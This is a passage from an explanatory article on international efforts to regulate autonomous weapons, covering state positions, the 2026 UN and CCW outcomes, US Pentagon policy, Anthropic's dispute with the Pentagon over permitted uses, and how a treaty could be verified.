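| Drone that hunts tanks for thirty minutes over a closed military area, with a working radio link | Allowed |
| The same drone without a radio link | Doubtful, since nobody could supervise it |
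| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles while an officer watches | Allowed |
| Human-operated drone | Not covered |

Drones without a radio link are the hardest case for the ICRC. Armies want autonomy largely because jamming cuts the link, so a strict duty to supervise the drone would rule out the use they want most. A looser duty, which a commander could meet by setting tight limits before launch, would allow that use, but no one could step in to stop a mistake.

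The line between weapons that target people and weapons that target objects is also not always clear. Soldiers in Ukraine ride motorcycles to the front, and a weapon that targets motorcycles will hit the rider. States would have to decide whether such a weapon targets a person or a vehicle.

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants a similar mix of bans and restrictions. It would ban weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, according to A News.

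### Where governments stand

Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push to open negotiations on a binding treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency that relayed a Reuters report.

The United States argues, as it did in its 2018 and 2019 papers, that autonomy can help armies follow the law. It has preferred voluntary commitments, such as the political declaration on military AI it launched in 2023. Its position has hardened since that year, when it voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, though that resolution only called for more study. It now votes against resolutions on the subject.

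Russia has long told the Geneva talks that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that no new binding rules are needed. Israel has also said that existing law is adequate, and both governments have argued that autonomous weapons could be more precise than people. Russia's position is less persuasive because its forces do not obey the existing law in Kherson.

China may be less in favour of a ban than it has sounded. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It also proposed a definition that covers only weapons that nobody can switch off once they start and that learn beyond what people expect. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so this ban would restrict China very little. In 2022 China suggested dividing autonomous weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones. Hindustan Times reports that in January 2026 Chinese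 state television showed one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones, though nobody has independently verified the claim.

India has preferred to keep the discussion within the CCW and has called a binding treaty premature. In 2021 diplomatic sources told Reuters that India, Russia and the United States were among the states that doubted that a treaty was needed, according to Nezavisne novine's *Diplomate u Ženevi bez dogovora o ograničenju robota ubica*. India voted against the 2023 resolution, and China abstained.

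Ukraine was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were prepared to accept one, according to LB.ua's summary of reporting by the *Guardian*. It took this position even though it is developing such weapons and fighting an enemy that appears to have used them. However, accepting a protocol in principle is easier than accepting a particular limit, and a strict duty of supervision would restrict drones that Ukraine needs to overcome jamming.

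### The vote in New York

In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted by 163 to five for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The other 25 of the UN's 193 members abstained or did not vote. China and India did not vote against the resolution, but they may be among those 25.

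Mostly the same states vote against each resolution. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, a broader resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to five in 2025. Four of the same states voted against it, with Burundi in place of Belarus.

These votes show states' opinions but are not binding. A government can vote for negotiations in New York without giving up any weapons, which may explain why 163 states backed the resolution but only about 100 pressed for binding rules soon afterwards at the CCW in Geneva. The CCW also has fewer members, which may account for some of the difference.

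### What happened in Geneva

In early September, the CCW's group of governmental experts agreed by consensus on elements for a possible instrument, covering the definition of autonomous weapons and limits on them. The experts did not settle whether the instrument should be binding. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots urged the CCW's parties to use these elements as the basis for a new protocol and to give negotiators one year to finish it.

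The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November and was due to close on the 20th, but talks ran overnight into the early hours of 21 November. Delegates gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol.

Julien Thöni, the conference's Swiss president, told reporters that some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that he expected the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate.

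Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that the result fell short of what Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted. He had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations and leaves office at the end of the year. A News reported that the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Procedural disputes also stopped the conference from reviewing how well states were carrying out the existing convention.

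Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said the parties were "pushing the can down the road". According to AP, activists blamed Russia for most of the obstruction. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

The outcome goes further than that of the previous review conference, in 2021. A majority of the CCW's members wanted curbs then, but the meeting produced only a vague statement about considering possible measures, The Seattle Times reported. The parties now have an agreed text and have told the experts to turn it into an instrument. But they still decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can block a binding protocol in 2028.

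Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one among themselves, outside the CCW. States did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after the CCW failed to ban either weapon. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither treaty. Such a treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage their use and trade, but at first it would probably bind few of the armies most likely to use them on a large scale.

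### What the United States asks of itself

American policy still rests on Directive 3000.09, which does not ban autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires appropriate human judgment and a weapon that has performed well under realistic conditions, according to the U.S. Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. It calls for faster adoption of AI in national security, but says that systems must be reliable and controllable and that commanders remain accountable. It does not say how much human judgment the new directive should require.

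The deadline was 3 September. The revision was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued the new version.

Members of Congress have tried to influence the revision. A Senate committee approved rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, while a House committee's less detailed bill would leave more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Neither version was certain to become law. Senator Gallego's office published questions to Hegseth, including how the updated directive would stop autonomous systems from hitting American troops.

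NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine says the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. These statements are compatible because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine concerns future wars.

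Hegseth is also building an organisation to field such weapons quickly, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which he announced on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to a Pentagon memo of 30 November obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the necessary laws.

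The Pentagon has not always followed its internal guidelines on AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that helps teach staff these principles had filled three of its ten posts, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The principles are also guidance, not formal policy like the directive. Still, the survey gives reason to doubt that staff would follow a requirement for human judgment without enforcement.

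### Can a company refuse?

In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current models were not reliable enough for such weapons.

The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. By October it had asked all the judges of the federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). Companies normally ask for this after losing before a smaller panel.

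Trump's June memorandum supports the Pentagon's position in the underlying argument, though it does not name Anthropic. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year.

The government reasonably argues that elected leaders should decide how an army fights, and a supplier that could switch off a weapon during a battle would endanger the troops using it. Those concerns are a weaker reason to punish a company for declining a sale in advance, especially when the company knows how its own model fails. A refusal protects civilians only while the company maintains it and no competitor takes the work. Google, for example, promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and dropped the promise in 2025.

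Refusals by the makers of large models would not have stopped the drones that Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia. Hindustan Times notes that software trained to recognise a single class of object can run on a consumer board. The computers in those drones cost from $249. Nvidia, which makes them, says it does not sell them in Russia, though buyers can find them on resale markets.

### How would anyone check?

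A treaty that allowed human-operated drones and restricted autonomous ones would have to distinguish between drones that can have the same airframe, camera and computer and differ only in their software. An inspector counting drones in a warehouse could not tell which were which, and an army could load different software the day after the inspection. It might even be able to change the software without landing the aircraft. In American tests, an uncrewed jet called the YFQ-44A switched between two companies' autonomy programs in mid-flight.

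Wreckage may therefore provide the best evidence. Investigators could read the target software from Zaporizhzhia because it was not encrypted, but a manufacturer that feared prosecution could easily encrypt it next time.

Opponents of a treaty can reasonably argue that honest states would give up a weapon while their rivals secretly kept it. Supporters can reply that the law of armed conflict seldom relies on inspections. Nobody inspects an army in advance to check that it will not shoot prisoners, but the ban on shooting them gives courts a rule to apply and military lawyers a reason to reject an order. Both arguments are reasonable, but the first matters more to a country at war with a neighbour that ignores the rules.

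Some limits would be easier to check than others. A target profile for the human body on a recovered computer would be strong evidence that someone had broken a ban on targeting people. Experts would need working copies of a weapon and many tests to show that it was unpredictable. A treaty could also require armies to record the target profile, area, time limit and flight log for every launch, and to give these records to investigators after a suspected violation. The records would be useful only if the army handed them over unaltered.
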